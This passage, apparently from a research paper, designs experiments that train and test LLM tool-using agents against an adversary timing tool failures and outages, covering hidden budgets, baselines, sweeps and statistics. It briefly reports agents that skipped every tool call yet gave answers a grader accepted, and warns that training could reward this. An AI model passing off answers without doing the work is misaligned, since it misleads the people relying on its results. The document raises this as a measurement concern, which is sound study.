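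The adversary should therefore be able to cause outages. Each outage would use one unit of budget, and the adversary would choose the tool and the starting call. The length of the outage would be random. If the tool recovers with a probability of 0.5 after each call, an agent that makes three attempts fails every time in 25% of outages. With a recovery probability of 0.1, this rises to 81%, which gives the agent a reason to look for another tool or do other work first.

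An outage should be measured in simulated time, so that the agent can learn that waiting or working on something else can be better than retrying. If the outage ended after enough calls to the broken tool, the agent would learn to keep calling it until it recovered. Agents already tend to retry. Kraishan found that after a fault they called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials.

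The budget then has to count outages instead of failed calls. Forty calls with a 2% failure rate produce an average of 0.8 failed calls per run. If all of these failures come from outages that last four calls on average, there are 0.2 outages per run on average, and a budget of one outage covers about 98% of runs.

### After the last failure

In the model that Mannor and colleagues solved exactly, the agent can safely drop its precautions once it sees that the adversary's budget is used up. An agent that always trains with exactly one visible failure could learn to do the same without seeing the budget, because nothing else goes wrong in a run after the first error message. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward this habit, but no experiment on tool failures seems to have tested for it.

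Suppose that reading a file back after saving it lowers the agent's success rate by half a percentage point, because it uses up calls, but prevents the 40-point loss from a failed write. The check is worthwhile if the write fails with a probability above $0.5/40$, or 1.25%. In training, a write never fails after the first failure, so the agent learns to skip the check from then on. In use, if failures are independent and have a probability of 2%, skipping the check lowers the success rate by 0.3 points on average. If the first failure was the start of a wider outage and the write now has a 20% chance of failing, skipping the check lowers it by 7.5 points.

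The budget should therefore vary from run to run and be hidden from the agent. One way is to draw it from the same distribution that set the cap. With 40 calls and a 2% failure rate per call, the budget would be zero failures in 45% of runs, one in 36%, two in 14% and three or more in 5%. The table shows how likely another failure is after one or two, if the adversary always uses its whole budget.

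| Budget | Another failure after the first | Another failure after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | 0% | – |
| Always two | 100% | 0% |
| Drawn for each run | 34% | 24% |

When the budget is drawn at random for each run, the agent can't conclude from any commonly seen number of failures that no more will come. If the budget never exceeded two, the agent could be certain of this after the second failure, so the draw should keep its rare high values. The 45% of runs with no failures also give the agent the ordinary practice it needs. The adversary still sees its own budget because it can't time failures well without it.

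### A test at equal failure counts

An experiment would have to test separately whether the adversary finds the agent's weak moments and whether training against it produces a better agent than training against failures at other moments.

The first needs only a fixed agent. The learned adversary is compared with simpler rules that cause the same number and kinds of failures. The table shows what each would achieve in the 40-call example if two of the three test runs come before the write. The greedy rule here causes a failure on every call where the agent would lose at least 10 points as a result, until it has no failures left to use.

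| Timing | Budget | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible timing | 2 | 50 points |
| Greedy | 2 | 20 points |
| Random, any call | 2 | 4.4 points |
| Random, among calls to the same kinds of tool | 2 | 50 points |
| Best position in a sweep | 1 | 40 points |

The greedy rule uses both failures on the first two test runs, leaving none for the write. A learned adversary that did no better would not have learned to wait.

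The second random rule separates the effect of choosing the right tool from the effect of choosing the right moment. It attacks the same kinds of call as the learned adversary, here one write and one test run, but picks at random among the calls of each kind. In this example it does as much harm as the best timing, because there is only one write and all test runs matter equally. An adversary that makes the agent lose 50 points here has learned which tools matter but nothing more about timing.

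A sweep makes one call fail per run, first at call 1, then at call 2, and so on up to call 40. With 100 runs per position, it takes 4,000 runs and measures each success rate to within about 5 percentage points. The results show when the agent is most vulnerable, without relying on a learned adversary. Call 12 may be a read in one task and a write in another, so the experimenter should also group the results by what the call does. The experimenter then uses fresh runs to compare a failure at the most damaging position with one timed by a learned adversary that has a budget of one.

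Equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of failures, because a run may end before the chosen call or the agent may never use the chosen tool. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the runs that were open to faults (12.2%) had none. In 17 of those 55, the agent made no tool call at all and still gave an answer that the grader found plausible. Training might make this behavior more common, since an agent that never calls a tool never encounters a failure. The experimenter should count the failures that actually occurred, keep the runs without any, and accept an answer only if the agent actually did the work behind it.

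Random numbers need the same care. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same seeds for every method so that all methods face matching faults. But the inputs that determine each fault also include the method's name, which could give two methods different faults from the same seed. A matched comparison should leave the name out. Kraishan adds a useful automatic test, run on every task before any data collection, to confirm that clean runs contain no faults, that each fault occurs exactly once and not too early, and that the same inputs produce the same fault.

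Two runs can have the same failure and the same outcome but differ in whether the agent could have noticed the failure. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal a false result in time, too late or never. Recording which of these happened in each run would show whether a well-timed silent failure worked because the agent was careless or because it could not have known in time.

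The second question requires training several agents from the same starting model: one without failures, one with randomly timed failures, one with the greedy rule and one with the learned adversary. All four should get the same number of runs and tool calls. The three trained with failures should also get the same number of failures and the same mix of clean and disturbed runs. Each version needs several independent training runs.

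All the finished agents then face the same tests:

- clean tasks, to measure what the training cost in ordinary performance
- random failures and the sweep
- a new adversary trained against each finished agent, with no limit on its credit
- an adversary built on a different language model, which took no part in training
- outages and error messages that none of the agents met in training.

The test includes clean tasks because an agent that checks every file twice may survive more failures but finish less work. Testing against new adversaries shows whether the agent has only memorised one opponent's behaviour.

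The differences may be small. With 150 tasks and three runs of each, as in the web agent's test, the difference between two success rates near 60% has a standard error of about 3.3 points if all runs are independent. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so Kraishan resamples whole tasks to estimate the error. Giving every agent the same tasks removes some of the noise, but a 3-point gain from learned timing would still need a larger test to distinguish it from chance.
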